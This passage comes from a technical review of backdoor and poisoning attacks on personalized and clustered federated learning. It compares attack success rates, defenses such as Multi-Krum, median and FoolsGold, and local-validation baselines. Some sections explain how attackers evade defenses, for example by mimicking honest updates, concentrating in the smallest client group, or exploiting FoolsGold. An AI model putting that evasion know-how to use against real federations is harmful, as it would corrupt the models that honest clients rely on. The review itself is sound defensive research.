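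The trigger in these tests was large. It covered a square of 8 by 8 pixels in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image, about 6% of the picture, and nearly 13% of a Fashion-MNIST image. This may help explain why even a plain attack, in which the malicious clients train on images with a fixed trigger, succeeded 59.8% of the time against FedRep on CIFAR-10. The same attack succeeded 43.7% of the time against fine-tuning a shared model. On Fashion-MNIST, it succeeded less often against FedRep (29.1%) than against fine-tuning (49.6%).

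Bad-PFL, from Fan and colleagues, uses a barely visible trigger that adds features of the target class to each image and weakens features of the image's real class. Honest clients learn to recognize the target class from their own data, so their training maintains the link between those features and the target label, which the attack depends on. The attacker again fully controls 10 of 100 clients but cannot tamper with the server or the honest clients.

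Fan and colleagues tested Bad-PFL and six earlier attacks against seven training methods. On CIFAR-10, the earlier attacks succeeded between 12.8% and 28.4% of the time against FedRep, while Bad-PFL succeeded 98.0% of the time. Against FedBN, Bad-PFL reached 82.2%, compared with 59.5% for the best earlier attack.

Bad-PFL's trigger is close to an adversarial example, a small change to an input that fools a model nobody has tampered with. The attack's success rate therefore includes whatever the trigger would achieve against a clean model. The harm to a client is the same either way, but a defense that removes malicious updates cannot remove weaknesses that a model acquires from honest data.

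Bad-PFL also worked on a Vision Transformer, a larger network that was already trained on other images before Fan and colleagues adapted it with FedRep. It succeeded 98.9% of the time, and Neurotoxin succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 28.4% on the default network. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the common practice of fine-tuning a large pretrained model, and private heads protected the model less than they protected the default network.

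Systems in which the server trains one network to generate a separate model for each client are also vulnerable to backdoors. *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* (2023) presents an attack on these systems that, with a modest number of compromised clients, succeeded against several robust training methods that the paper adapted to this setting.

### Why the results differ

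The table compares attacks on methods with private heads. The share of updates is an average over rounds for the clients' usual participation.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Share of updates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, fixed triggers | Data | 0.5% to 1% | Below 20% (blended picture) or 10% (others) |
| Ye, Chen and colleagues, data poisoning | Data | 40% | 14.4% (MNIST) |
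| Ye, Chen and colleagues, BapFL | Data and training | 40% | 94.2% (MNIST), 58.9% (CIFAR-10) |
| Lyu and colleagues, plain attack | Data and training | 10% | 59.8% (CIFAR-10) |
| Lyu and colleagues, PFedBA | Data, training and an adapted trigger | 10% | 99.4% (CIFAR-10) |
| Fan and colleagues, earlier attacks | Data and training | 10% | 12.8% to 28.4% (CIFAR-10) |
| Fan and colleagues, Bad-PFL | Data, training and an adapted trigger | 10% | 98.0% (CIFAR-10) |

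The favorable results of Qin and colleagues hold for an attacker who poisons data, uses a fixed trigger and rarely takes part in training. They called this the more practical threat because such an attacker needs no access to the training software. That reasoning fits someone who slips bad examples into an honest client's data, but not a malicious client, which runs its own training and so already has that access.

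The newer attacks do not need frequent participation to succeed. Fan and colleagues also tested Bad-PFL with a single compromised client that the server selected about once every ten rounds, as often as in Qin and colleagues' tests. Its success rate still reached 94.0%, while Neurotoxin and another earlier attack did poorly.

Ye, Chen and colleagues found that FedBN gave negligible protection even against data poisoning, whereas Qin and colleagues found it effective. The attackers' share of the updates was at least 40 times as large in the first study as in the second. This may explain the disagreement, but the networks and data also differed.

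Other details of an experiment can matter as much. In Lyu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin succeeded against FedRep 55.9% of the time, about twice the rate Fan and colleagues measured with the same number of compromised clients. The two groups used different triggers and networks. A low success rate for one attack in one setup is therefore weak evidence that a personalization method is safe.

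### Adding other defenses

A system could combine private heads with a robust aggregation rule at the server or a cleaning step on the client. The next table gives the success rates, in percent, of the three newer attacks against clients with private heads and an additional defense. Neural attention distillation retrains a suspect model on clean data under the guidance of a fine-tuned copy. A dash marks a combination that the paper's main tests did not include.

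| Additional defense | BapFL (MNIST) | PFedBA (Fashion-MNIST) | Bad-PFL (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 93.3 | 98.0 |
| Clipping | 46.1 | – | 97.3 |
| Median | 46.8 | – | 77.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 52.9 | 88.8 | – |
| Multi-Krum | 9.2 | 91.9 | 96.2 |
| Fine-tuning after training | 94.6 | – | 97.0 |
| Simple-Tuning | 88.7 | – | – |
| Neural attention distillation | – | 85.4 | 86.3 |

Simple-Tuning barely affected BapFL, because a new head trained on clean images learns to respond to the features that the attack exploits. Multi-Krum was the only defense to bring BapFL's success rate below 10%, but it required the server to know that two of the five participants were malicious. Ye, Chen and colleagues then showed that attackers could evade Multi-Krum by keeping their models close to honestly trained ones, which raised the success rate to 70.6%.

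Multi-Krum did little against PFedBA and Bad-PFL, whose updates resemble honest ones. DnC and FLAME, two server defenses designed to detect or filter out poisoned updates, also did little to stop PFedBA. On Fashion-MNIST, its success rate against FedRep was 91.5% under DnC and 87.0% under FLAME. Median aggregation limited Bad-PFL the most without ruining the model, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from about 80% to 70%. A rule that uses only the sign of each aggregated parameter change cut the attack's success rate to 20.3%, but also cut accuracy to 34.5%.

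Combining defenses helps more against less careful attackers. In Lyu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, adding Multi-Krum to FedRep lowered the plain attack's success rate from 59.8% to 11.2% and hardly changed accuracy. This agrees with Mitra and colleagues' aircraft-engine experiment.

Fine-tuning also helped against some older attacks. After 45 more training steps on clean data, Neurotoxin's success rate against FedBN fell from 59.5% to 18.4%, while Bad-PFL's fell only from 82.2% to 80.1%. Fine-tuning worked better here than Qin and colleagues found, which suggests that clean training weakens backdoors whose features overlap with ordinary ones.

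Newer proposals place more of the defense with the client. *BDPFL* (2025) uses explainable distillation, in which one model learns from another. In *PFL-ALP*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) have clients purify their models locally with an attention-based method. They argue that existing defenses often depend on extra data, expose clients to attacks that infer private information, or become unstable when clients' data differ. The demanding test for either approach is an attacker who adapts to it, as BapFL's attacker did to Multi-Krum.

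### Which clients a backdoor reaches

All the success rates above are averages over clients. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) examined which clients are affected in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. They used FEMNIST with 3,400 clients and a collection of Twitter posts with 5,600, and compromised 0.1% to 1% of the clients. In their attack, CollaPois, the compromised clients fully control their own training and all pull the shared model toward the same backdoored model.

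They ranked honest clients by the sum of ordinary accuracy and attack success, divided them into four groups, and measured how similar each group's mix of labels was to the attackers'. A similarity of 1 means the mixes are identical. The table shows their FEMNIST results.

| Group of honest clients | Similarity to the attackers' data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
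| Rest of the top quarter | 0.91 | 67.1% |
| Rest of the top half | 0.90 | 58.2% |
| Bottom half | 0.85 | 31.6% |

With groups of these sizes, the average success rate is about 47%, which doesn't represent either the clients who are almost fully exposed or the half with much lower risk. Attack success is one of the two factors used to rank clients, so part of the difference in success between groups comes from the ranking itself. The similarity scores aren't used in the ranking, but they fall in the same order. Lai and colleagues explain that clients with data like the attackers' also have gradients that point in similar directions to the attackers', so their training does less to resist the backdoor.

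With only 0.5% of clients compromised, the CollaPois backdoor succeeded more than 70% of the time against 15% of the honest clients, even with robust training. Two of the methods tested were personalized. FedDC, which adjusts for the drift between local and global models, held back several older attacks on FEMNIST, but CollaPois reached an average success rate of 91.3% there. MetaFed passes knowledge between neighboring clients. With clipping or added noise, the attack's average success rate against MetaFed was lower, but the backdoor still reached more than 60% of honest clients.

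The same study found that greater differences between clients can make an attack easier. Attack success averaged 83.3% when clients' label mixes differed most and 79.9% when they were nearly alike. Its explanation is that honest updates point in scattered directions and partly cancel, while the attackers all push the same way. Suppose 100 clients send updates of equal length and each honest update works against the attackers at the same angle. If half the length of each honest update opposes the attack, about 33 attackers are needed to outweigh the rest. If the honest updates are almost at right angles to the attack, say five degrees off, about 8 are enough.

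With private heads, heterogeneity has the opposite effect, and a much larger one. When Ye, Chen and colleagues gave clients very different label mixes, BapFL's success rate on MNIST fell to 46.8%, compared with nearly 100% when the mixes were similar. In Fan and colleagues' tests, Neurotoxin succeeded against FedRep 95.3% of the time when clients had similar data and 28.4% when their data differed. Heads trained on different data respond differently to the same features, so a backdoor that works on the attacker's head often fails on another client's. Honest clients whose data resemble the attacker's get the least protection, and they also benefit most from the attacker's apparent cooperation.

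## Whether attackers can exploit the choice of whom to trust

A robust rule for a single model relies on the majority of clients. Personalized and clustered methods rely instead on the members of a group, on clients with similar updates, or on all clients up to a weight of λ. Attackers can therefore try to meet a method's criteria for trust instead of outnumbering all honest clients. Their success depends on what information the method uses and whether they can alter it.

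### The majority each group needs

Suppose a federation has 300 honest clients in groups of 100, 100, 70 and 30, plus 40 attackers. The attackers are 12% of all clients, but if they all join the smallest group, they make up 57% of it, and no robust rule can protect its 30 honest members. The table shows what the same 40 attackers could do elsewhere. The last column gives f/(n − 2f), the lowest robustness coefficient any rule can have.

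| Where the 40 attackers go | Their share there | Lowest possible κ |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all clients | 12% | 0.15 |
| A group of 100 | 29% | 0.67 |
| The group of 70 | 36% | 1.33 |
| The group of 30 | 57% | None |

κ multiplies the spread of the honest updates, and members of a group differ less than clients in general, so a group can have a higher κ and still have a smaller error. By this measure, attackers in a group of 100 can do less damage than in the whole federation if the spread within the group is below about 23% of the overall spread. For the group of 70, the limit is about 12%. Grouping can therefore protect a large, uniform group even when every attacker joins it.

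The smallest group loses its honest majority once 30 attackers (9% of the federation) join it. The robust clustering theorem of Tao and colleagues allows only three attackers here, because it requires them to number less than an eighth of the smallest group's honest members.

If the attackers in this example concentrated on one group, 270 of the 300 honest clients would be in groups with no attackers, so average accuracy would reveal little of the harm to the other 30. Managoli and colleagues' analysis of mean estimation, described earlier, also found that concentrating on a few groups is the attackers' best strategy.

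The server cannot detect such an attack from group sizes. If all 40 attackers join the smallest group, which has 30 honest clients, the server sees groups of 100, 100, 70 and 70 and cannot tell which group of 70 is mostly hostile. The server could refuse to form small groups. If it merged the 30 honest clients, and the attackers with them, into the other group of 70, attackers would make up only 29% of the combined group, but the 30 would get a model trained mostly on data unlike their own.

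In Federated-Clustering, each client averages the gradients near its own. Attackers can target every honest client at once by sending each one a different gradient that falls just inside that client's radius. All 40 attackers can therefore count as neighbors of all 300 honest clients.

Methods with shared features and private heads have no groups for attackers to join. All clients train the same feature layers, so attackers remain 12% of the clients who influence those layers. The remaining risk is to features that only a few honest clients use, and the analysis by Toso and colleagues covers this risk only when κ is very low.

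### Declared membership and fake identities

In IFCA, the server cannot check whether clients honestly report which group's model they picked. No one appears to have published a test of IFCA's robust version against attackers who all join the smallest group.

A takeover of the smallest group would be partly self-limiting. As the group's model got worse, its honest members would switch to another group's model once that model had a lower loss on their data. They would lose the model that suited them but avoid the corrupted one. The switch would also harm their new group. If 30 newcomers joined 70 existing members, they would make up 30% of the enlarged group, and its robust rule would have to handle their unusual updates.

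The server could instead assign clients to groups by comparing their updates, as Sattler and colleagues do. Attackers would then have to imitate the group they want to join, which is easier if they have data like that group's. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) examines how much such data help attackers. It distinguishes compromised clients, real devices that an attacker controls, from fake clients, which an attacker creates and which hold no real data.

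The tests used CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 real clients and a single global model, with the median as the robust rule. The table shows the results when 20% of clients were malicious. The estimated costs assume that an attacker pays one dollar per hijacked device and that one device in a hundred holds relevant data.

| Malicious clients | Accuracy of the global model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | 32.8% | $251 |
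| 244 fake and 5 compromised | 11.5% | $500 |
| 200 compromised | 10.6% | $20,000 |

In the mixed attack, the adversary used data from the five compromised clients to generate synthetic images for the fake ones. The attack did almost as much damage as 200 compromised clients at a fortieth of the cost. Mozaffari and colleagues did not test clustered methods, but the result suggests they may be vulnerable too. An attacker could learn what a group's data look like from a few compromised members, and 244 fake clients would overwhelm any of the four groups in the example above.

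Fake clients are a threat only where an attacker can create them. Mozaffari and colleagues consider creating many of them unrealistic for well-protected applications such as Gboard and Siri, but possible for applications built on third-party software.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests a system that admits only clients with a verified identity. Without that check, the AUC of plain averaging fell to 0.83 when two of twelve clients were fake and to 0.57 when five of fifteen were. An AUC of 1 means a perfect classifier, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

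The same experiments tested FoolsGold, a defense that gives less weight to clients whose past updates are very similar, on the assumption that one attacker controls them. It kept the AUC at 0.89 against fake clients that sent identical updates, even when they were 60% of all clients. But under an adaptive attack, five fake clients had about a third of the total weight in round 10 and all of it by round 26, because FoolsGold now treated the honest clients, rather than the fake ones, as suspicious.

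FoolsGold is hard to combine with clustered methods because it treats similar updates as a sign of an attack, while clustered methods use similarity to decide which clients to trust. Honest members of a well-formed group should send similar updates, so FoolsGold could penalize them.

Verifying clients' identities avoids this conflict and makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to compromise real participants. But it does not stop a genuine client from attacking. It also does not establish which group a client belongs to, unless the federation can verify that separately, for example by confirming which scanner a hospital uses.

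### Corrupted starting models and late defection

Clustered methods are also vulnerable before the groups have formed. The convergence proofs for IFCA and its robust version hold only if the starting models are good. Tao and colleagues suggest that clients could first send the server information that it would use to choose these models. Attackers could falsify that information, so this step would need its own protection.

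Recursive splitting has a similar weakness because each group starts from a model that all clients, including attackers, have trained. The experiments with IFCA and its robust version do not include deliberately corrupted starting models, so the size of this risk is unclear.

An attacker can also behave honestly until the server assigns it to a group, and then attack. This matters most for methods that do not revisit group assignments, such as recursive splitting and the 2019 method of Ghosh and others, because the attacker is already among the clients it wants to harm. Plain averaging within the group would give it unlimited influence. A robust aggregation rule would limit the damage as long as most members of the group were honest.

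Methods that compare clients in every round can respond to a change in behavior. If a client in Federated-Clustering suddenly sends a gradient far from those of the other clients, they stop using it in that same round, regardless of how the client behaved before.

Several experiments with a single global model include attacks that start late. In the experiments by Kritharakis and colleagues, the server could still identify the attackers using its trusted dataset. In the study of health records, genuine clients started training on inverted labels in the tenth round, an attack that verifying identities does not prevent. None of the clustered methods described earlier has a comparable test of clients that turn malicious after joining a group.

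### Choosing λ and λ_D under attack

A client that mixes its own training with everyone else's doesn't choose a group, but it has to decide how much to rely on the others, which is set by λ. The best λ depends on how many attackers there are and how much honest clients differ, and the client can learn these only from messages that may come from attackers. Allouah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the fine-tuned λ as the one that turns out best in retrospect.

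Their mean-estimation example shows what attackers could gain by misleading a client. It has 500 honest clients and 100 attackers. The honest clients' true means have a variance of 4, and each honest client's local average has a noise variance of 11.25. A client could estimate the variance of the true means by taking the variance of all the averages it receives and subtracting 11.25.

If the attackers all send the honest average, the clients seem more alike than they are. The estimate of how much they differ falls from 4 to about 1.5, and λ rises from 0.59 to 0.71. The attackers can then exploit this extra trust. If half of them instead send values 20 units too high and the other half 20 units too low, the estimate rises to about 68 and λ falls to 0.11, so the client almost stops collaborating.

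Neither deception raises the client's error much here. With the lowest possible κ, its expected squared error is at most about 8.8 at the correct λ, 9.6 when it trusts too much and 10.3 when it trusts too little. All three bounds are below the client's error of 11.25 when it trains alone, because the robust rule limits what attackers can do at any λ.

A mistake about the number of attackers does much more harm. If there were 240 of them instead of 100, κ could not be lower than 2. A client that kept λ at 0.59 could then have an error of about 26, even with a rule that achieved κ = 2.

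Ditto's clients face the same decision when they set the pull strength λ_D. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each client chose from three values by testing them on its own validation data, which made up 8% of its examples. In the main experiments, the values were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under strong attacks and 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise, although the paper's appendix also lists lower values. Clients with fewer than four validation examples used a fixed value of 0.1 under strong attacks and 1 otherwise.

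Li and colleagues counted an attack as strong if it used model replacement or if more than half of the clients were adversarial. They assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong, but did not explain how. A client sees only the global model and its own data, so it has no direct way to count the attackers or measure their updates.

Given this knowledge, local selection worked well. Li and colleagues compared it with the best single λ_D for all clients, which they chose using only honest clients' validation data. The difference was usually less than two percentage points, and local selection did better in a few cases. Its largest loss was 4.3 points, on FEMNIST when half the clients sent random updates.

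This comparison does not show what happens when clients misjudge the attack, but the earlier results for fixed values give some idea. When half the Fashion MNIST clients used model replacement, accuracy was about 13 points lower with λ_D at 1 than at 0.1. A client with too few validation examples to choose λ_D itself would use the higher value if it mistook the attack for a weak one.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

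Many robust rules, such as the trimmed mean, also need an estimate of the number of attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) works out what happens when this estimate is wrong.

Let f̂ be the number of attackers that the rule can tolerate and f the actual number. If f̂ is too low, the damage can be unlimited and training can diverge. If f̂ is at least f, the rule's coefficient satisfies

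$$\kappa\;\ge\;\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

and a suitable rule comes within a constant factor of this limit. The limit grows with f̂ even if no attacker is present, so an overly cautious server gives up some accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 16 clients that trained a single model on CIFAR-10. The server used a trimmed mean, and the attackers sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score about 10%.

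| Attackers the server allows for | None present, similar data | None present, very different data | Four present, similar data | Four present, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

Missing a single attacker ruined the model, even though these attackers sent only noise. Allowing for too many attackers reduced performance only slightly when clients had similar data, but by up to 22 points when their data were very different.

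Clustering makes the number of attackers harder to estimate, because the server needs an estimate for every group and attackers choose how to divide themselves. In the example with 40 attackers, the server might know the total but not which groups they joined. To be safe, it would have to protect each group of 100 against all 40. Even if no attackers joined a group, the lower limit on κ there would still be 0.67, so the threat of an attack on one group reduces the guaranteed accuracy of the others.

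The experimental results are more encouraging for clustering than this limit suggests. Members of a well-formed group have similar data, and heavy trimming lowered accuracy by only two or three points when data were similar. A server that clusters clients well can therefore trim heavily, but no amount of trimming will protect a group in which attackers are the majority.

The method of Kritharakis and colleagues does not require the number of attackers to be known. It requires only one honest client and an honest server with a trusted dataset. That dataset may not cover every kind of client, but each honest client can test models in the same way on its own clean data.

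### Testing models on a client's own data

A client can hold back some of its examples, test several models on them and keep the best. The candidates might be a model it trained alone, a partly collaborative model and the global model. Attackers can corrupt the last two, but they cannot alter the first or the test. Testing models this way is the best defense against most of the manipulations above because it does not depend on how many attackers there are, which group they joined or what they claim about themselves.

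Its reliability depends on the number of validation examples, s. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the average of s independent measurements is likely to be from its expected value. For one model's error rate, the chance of missing by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2sε²). With K candidates, the chance that any of the estimates misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

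$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2s}} .$$

For three candidates, ln(2K/0.05) is ln 120, or about 4.79. The table shows the resulting margins in percentage points. The chosen model can be worse than the best candidate by up to twice the margin, since the chosen model's estimate may be too high and the best candidate's too low. The last column shows how many examples a client would need in total if it held back 8% of them, as in the Ditto experiments.

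| Validation examples | Margin for each error estimate | Largest loss from choosing wrongly | Total examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 44 | 625 |
| 200 | 11 | 22 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 12,500 |

A client with 1,000 validation examples can reliably reject a badly damaged model, but a client with 50 may not be able to tell a model with a 20% error rate from one with a 60% error rate. The check is therefore weakest for clients with little data, which also have the most to gain from collaborating.

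Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative margins because it covers every possible error rate. For models that are wrong about 20% of the time, a normal approximation gives margins of about 14 points with 50 examples and 3 points with 1,000. Testing 100 models on 50 examples raises the Hoeffding margin only from 22 to 29 points, so a client could test the models of many other clients separately. The calculation assumes that nobody has adapted the candidates to the validation examples. If a client uses the same examples in every round and attackers can see which models it accepts, they may gradually learn how to get malicious models accepted.

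Average accuracy can also hide an attack on one class. García Trillos, Akash and colleagues studied this problem in *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (2024). They considered clustered learning without a server, where clients give more weight to models with a low loss on their own data. An attacker with plenty of data can train a model to perform well on most classes but mislabel one.

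Suppose there are ten equally common classes. An honest client with little data offers a model that is right 80% of the time in every class. The attacker's model is right 95% of the time in nine classes and never in the tenth. Its average accuracy is 85.5%, so a client that chooses by average accuracy alone would pick the attacker's model.

Testing each class separately would expose the attack, but it requires many more examples. With three candidates and ten classes, a client must estimate 30 error rates. A client with 1,000 validation examples has about 100 per class, which gives a margin of error of 19 points. A client with 50 examples has five per class and a margin of 84 points, which is too wide to confirm even a drop in accuracy from 80% to zero.

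García Trillos and colleagues propose a second test instead. Each client first keeps only the models with the lowest loss on its data, then gives more weight to those that do well on a separate robustness criterion. They report that the method withstood label-flipping attacks, and they prove that honest clients' models can converge to the correct model despite attackers. The proof assumes infinitely many clients, all with the same loss function.

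Clients using the method still have to anticipate what kind of harm to look for, because different attacks may require different robustness criteria. The proof also requires the fraction of models that pass the first test to be below a limit that shrinks as the share of honest clients falls.

Against backdoors, even a large validation set does not help, because the trigger does not appear in it.

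## Whether personalized models beat training alone

A client that tests several models on its own data can always keep the one it trained alone, so collaboration helps only if it produces a better model. Most published tests of personalization under attack instead compare personalized models with a global model that the attack has damaged. A personalized model can outperform that global model without resisting the attack, because it fits its client's data better and would do so even if every client were honest.

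Ditto did only slightly better than training alone on Stack Overflow tags when 10% of clients mounted a model replacement attack. Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 31.8% for Ditto, 31.1% for clients that trained alone, and zero for the global model.

### Separating a better fit from resistance to attack

The two effects come apart if an experiment measures local-only, global and personalized models, each with and without attackers. Let L, G and P be their average accuracies when everyone is honest, and let G′ and P′ be the accuracies of the global and personalized models under attack. L needs no second value, since other clients cannot poison a model trained alone. The personalized model's lead over the global one is then

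$$P'-G'=\underbrace{(P-G)}_{\text{better fit}}+\underbrace{\big[(G-G')-(P-P')\big]}_{\text{smaller loss under attack}} .$$

Only the second part is resistance to attack. Whether a client should take part at all depends on a different quantity:

$$P'-L=\underbrace{(P-L)}_{\text{gain from collaborating}}-\underbrace{(P-P')}_{\text{damage from the attack}} .$$

Clients benefit from collaborating as long as the attack does less harm than the good collaboration would do without an attack. A method can resist an attack far better than a global model and still leave its clients no better off than if they had trained alone.

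The part of personalization's gain that comes from better fit grows as clients become more different. In the attack-free experiments of *APFL* (2025), which presents a different method from the earlier one of that name, plain averaging got worse as clients' data diverged, while existing personalized methods improved because each client's data became easier to fit. Tests on very heterogeneous clients therefore tend to overstate protection against attackers if they compare personalized models only with the global model.

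### Ditto's results against local-only training

Li and colleagues reported local-only training in every setting. The table shows both equations applied to some of their results, in percent or percentage points. The global model uses plain averaging, and each Ditto client chooses its own pull strength. Vehicle is a two-class task with 23 clients.

| Dataset and attack | Alone | Global | Ditto | Lead over global: better fit | Lead over global: smaller loss | Lead over training alone |
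|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, label poisoning, 20% | 62.0 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 18.2 |
| FEMNIST, model replacement, 20% | 62.0 | 36.4 | 61.3 | 3.0 | 21.9 | −0.7 |
| Fashion MNIST, model replacement, 50% | 87.6 | 27.5 | 87.3 | 3.2 | 56.6 | −0.3 |
| CelebA, model replacement, 20% | 69.0 | 51.5 | 68.9 | 0.0 | 17.4 | −0.1 |
| Stack Overflow, label poisoning, 20% | 31.1 | 15.3 | 32.3 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
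| Vehicle, model replacement, 50% | 84.0 | 35.0 | 82.2 | 0.6 | 46.6 | −1.8 |

In the first row, Ditto beats the global model only because it fits each client's data better, since both lost about 3 points to the attack. Ditto was still 18 points more accurate than training alone, because one writer's examples are too few to learn 62 kinds of character well. In the second row, Ditto lost 22 points, half as much as the global model, but this erased the advantage of about 21 points that it had over training alone without attackers.

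Differences of about one percentage point mean little here. Even the accuracy of local-only training on FEMNIST ranges from 60.7% to 62.7% across the attacks, presumably because each average covers a different set of honest clients.

Li and colleagues tested this way of choosing λ_D on five datasets, in 45 combinations of dataset and attack. Ditto beat training alone in 34 of them, and its largest shortfall was 2.3 points. This good record depends on clients knowing when an attack is strong, so that they can weaken the pull toward the global model. On the version of FEMNIST with five kinds of character per client, Ditto with λ_D fixed at 1 reached 42.3% accuracy when 80% of clients sent random updates, compared with 90.2% for clients that trained alone.

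Some of the earlier results also look weaker when compared with local-only training. When a fifth of the clients on that same dataset used model replacement, Ditto reached 88.8% and plain fine-tuning 75.1%, but training alone reached 90.3%. Even without an attack, local-only training reached 91.5% there, while the best global model reached 72.7%.

The opposite happened on CelebA. With 20% of clients using model replacement, the single global model protected by the median beat Ditto, and it beat local-only training by 18 points. A robust rule can also restore some of the benefit of personalization. In the second row of the table, adding clipping at the server raises Ditto to 67.2%, 5 points better than training alone.

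### Tests in which training alone wins without an attack

Some personalized methods are less accurate than local-only training even without attackers. Werner and colleagues compared several on handwritten digits, with 300 honest clients in four groups. The table gives accuracy in percent for their two tasks.

| Method | Rotated digits | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only training | 71.3 | 75.2 |
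| Global model | 46.6 | 22.2 |
| Ditto | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| IFCA | 54.6 | 65.4 |
| Federated-Clustering | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| Training with the true groups | 84.7 | 85.1 |

Federated-Clustering scored 4.1 points higher than local-only training on one task and 1.8 points higher on another. A method given the true groups would have scored 13.4 and 9.9 points higher, so Federated-Clustering achieved about a third of that gain on the first task and a fifth on the second.

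When Werner and colleagues tuned Ditto's λ_D, the best value was zero, which is local-only training, so they fixed it at 1 instead. The table therefore shows Ditto with more reliance on the global model than suited these clients, and a properly tuned Ditto would have matched the first row.

IFCA's result depends heavily on the setup. Ghosh and colleagues found that it did far better than training alone on a similar task with rotated digits, but they used at least four times as many clients.

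The broadest recent comparison comes from Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2025), in *Whom to Trust?*. They tested six earlier personalized methods, including Ditto, pFedMe and the APFL of Deng and colleagues, against local-only training and against a model trained on everyone's pooled data. All clients were honest. They varied how clients differed:

- In the label tests, 15 clients held different mixes of classes from CIFAR-10 or Fashion MNIST.
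- In the style tests, each client held one style of image, such as sketches or webcam photographs, from the collections DomainNet and Office-10.
- In the combined tests, they split each style among five clients with two classes each, which gave 30 clients on DomainNet and 20 on Office-10.

All six methods did worse than local-only training in the combined tests. On DomainNet, training alone reached 84.6%, while Ditto, the best of the six, reached 81.5%. On Office-10 the figures were 86.8% and 82.5%. Results were much closer in the label tests. With two classes per client on CIFAR-10, training alone reached 88.01%, and four of the six methods came within about a tenth of a point of it. In the style tests, however, Ditto beat local-only training on all six DomainNet styles, by 3 points on average.

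Abourayya and colleagues conclude that personalization helps only in a narrow range of conditions, where one model does not suit every client but clients can still learn from each other. They also question whether tests with two classes per client are well designed, since those clients need so little help.

Their own method, FedMosaic, did beat training alone in the combined tests, by roughly 2 to 4 points. Clients do not exchange parameters. They label a shared public set of images, and each client trains on the resulting consensus with a weight of

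$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{loss on the consensus labels}-\text{loss on own data}}{\text{loss on own data}}\right).$$

If the two losses are equal, the weight is 1. If a client's model has five times as much loss on the consensus as on the client's own data, the weight is about 0.02 and the client effectively trains alone. Accuracy did not fall below that of local-only training even when the public images left out some classes.

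This is a useful property for a defense, but there is little evidence of how well it works under attack. The one relevant experiment tested whether a client with flipped labels would learn to ignore the other four, and it did. The experiment did not measure harm to those four honest clients. Clients also report their confidence in each label, and the server weights their votes by it, so a malicious client could gain influence by overstating its confidence unless the server limits how much confidence a client can claim.

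Although some recent comparisons favor training alone, *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a good global model on each client's data beats three versions of local-only training and the other personalized methods it tests. The result depends on the strength of both the global model and the local baseline, so there is reason to measure them again in each new setting.

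### Attack experiments that leave out the local baseline

The strongest recent results under attack do not include a comparison with training alone. Toso and colleagues, who test shared features with private heads, report large gains over a common model but include no baseline of clients training alone, in either the main experiments or the appendix. The gains therefore do not show that clients benefited from one another.

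As a rough comparison, Abourayya and colleagues' local-only clients, also with two classes of CIFAR-10 images each, reached 88.0%, while Toso and colleagues' private heads reached 88.5%. The networks differed, and Abourayya and colleagues used 15 clients instead of 100, so each client probably had several times as many images. Still, fitting to local data could account for most or even all of the 88.5%.

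Collaboration probably improved accuracy on FEMNIST. Private heads reached about 92%, while local-only training reached only about 62% in Li and colleagues' experiments. Differences in setup could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. On the school examination data, a regression fitted to each school's own pupils would be a fairer local baseline than the school's average score.

Werner and colleagues also dropped the local baseline when they added attackers. Without attackers, Federated-Clustering beat training alone by only 1.8 points on that task, so even a slightly damaging attack could erase its advantage.

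No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare local-only, global and personalized models under attack. Zhang and colleagues describe the harm in their benchmark as damage to the global model.

### Averages and the clients who lose

An average gain can hide clients that would have done better training alone. In the style tests on Office-10, each client held images from one source, so the results of Abourayya and colleagues show every client separately. The table gives accuracy in percent.

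| Client's images | Alone | Ditto | Deng and colleagues' APFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 71.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 |
| Caltech | 38.7 | 57.9 | 39.1 |
| DSLR camera | 81.3 | 78.4 | 50.9 |
| Webcam | 76.3 | 78.4 | 69.6 |

Among honest clients, Ditto's average gain was 5.6 points, but most of it came from the Caltech client, and the DSLR client lost nearly 3 points. With APFL, the DSLR client lost 30 points.

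Li and colleagues report the standard deviation of accuracy across clients, which measures how unequal the results are but not which clients gained. When 10% of FEMNIST clients used model replacement, accuracy averaged 68.5% with Ditto and 62.2% with local-only training, with standard deviations of 15 and 14 points. The number of clients that did worse with Ditto depends on how strongly clients' accuracies under the two methods are correlated. If the gains are normally distributed and the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.8, between a quarter and a third of honest clients would have done better alone, despite an average gain of 6.3 points. Some of those losses would only be noise from small test sets, but we can't tell how many from the published averages.

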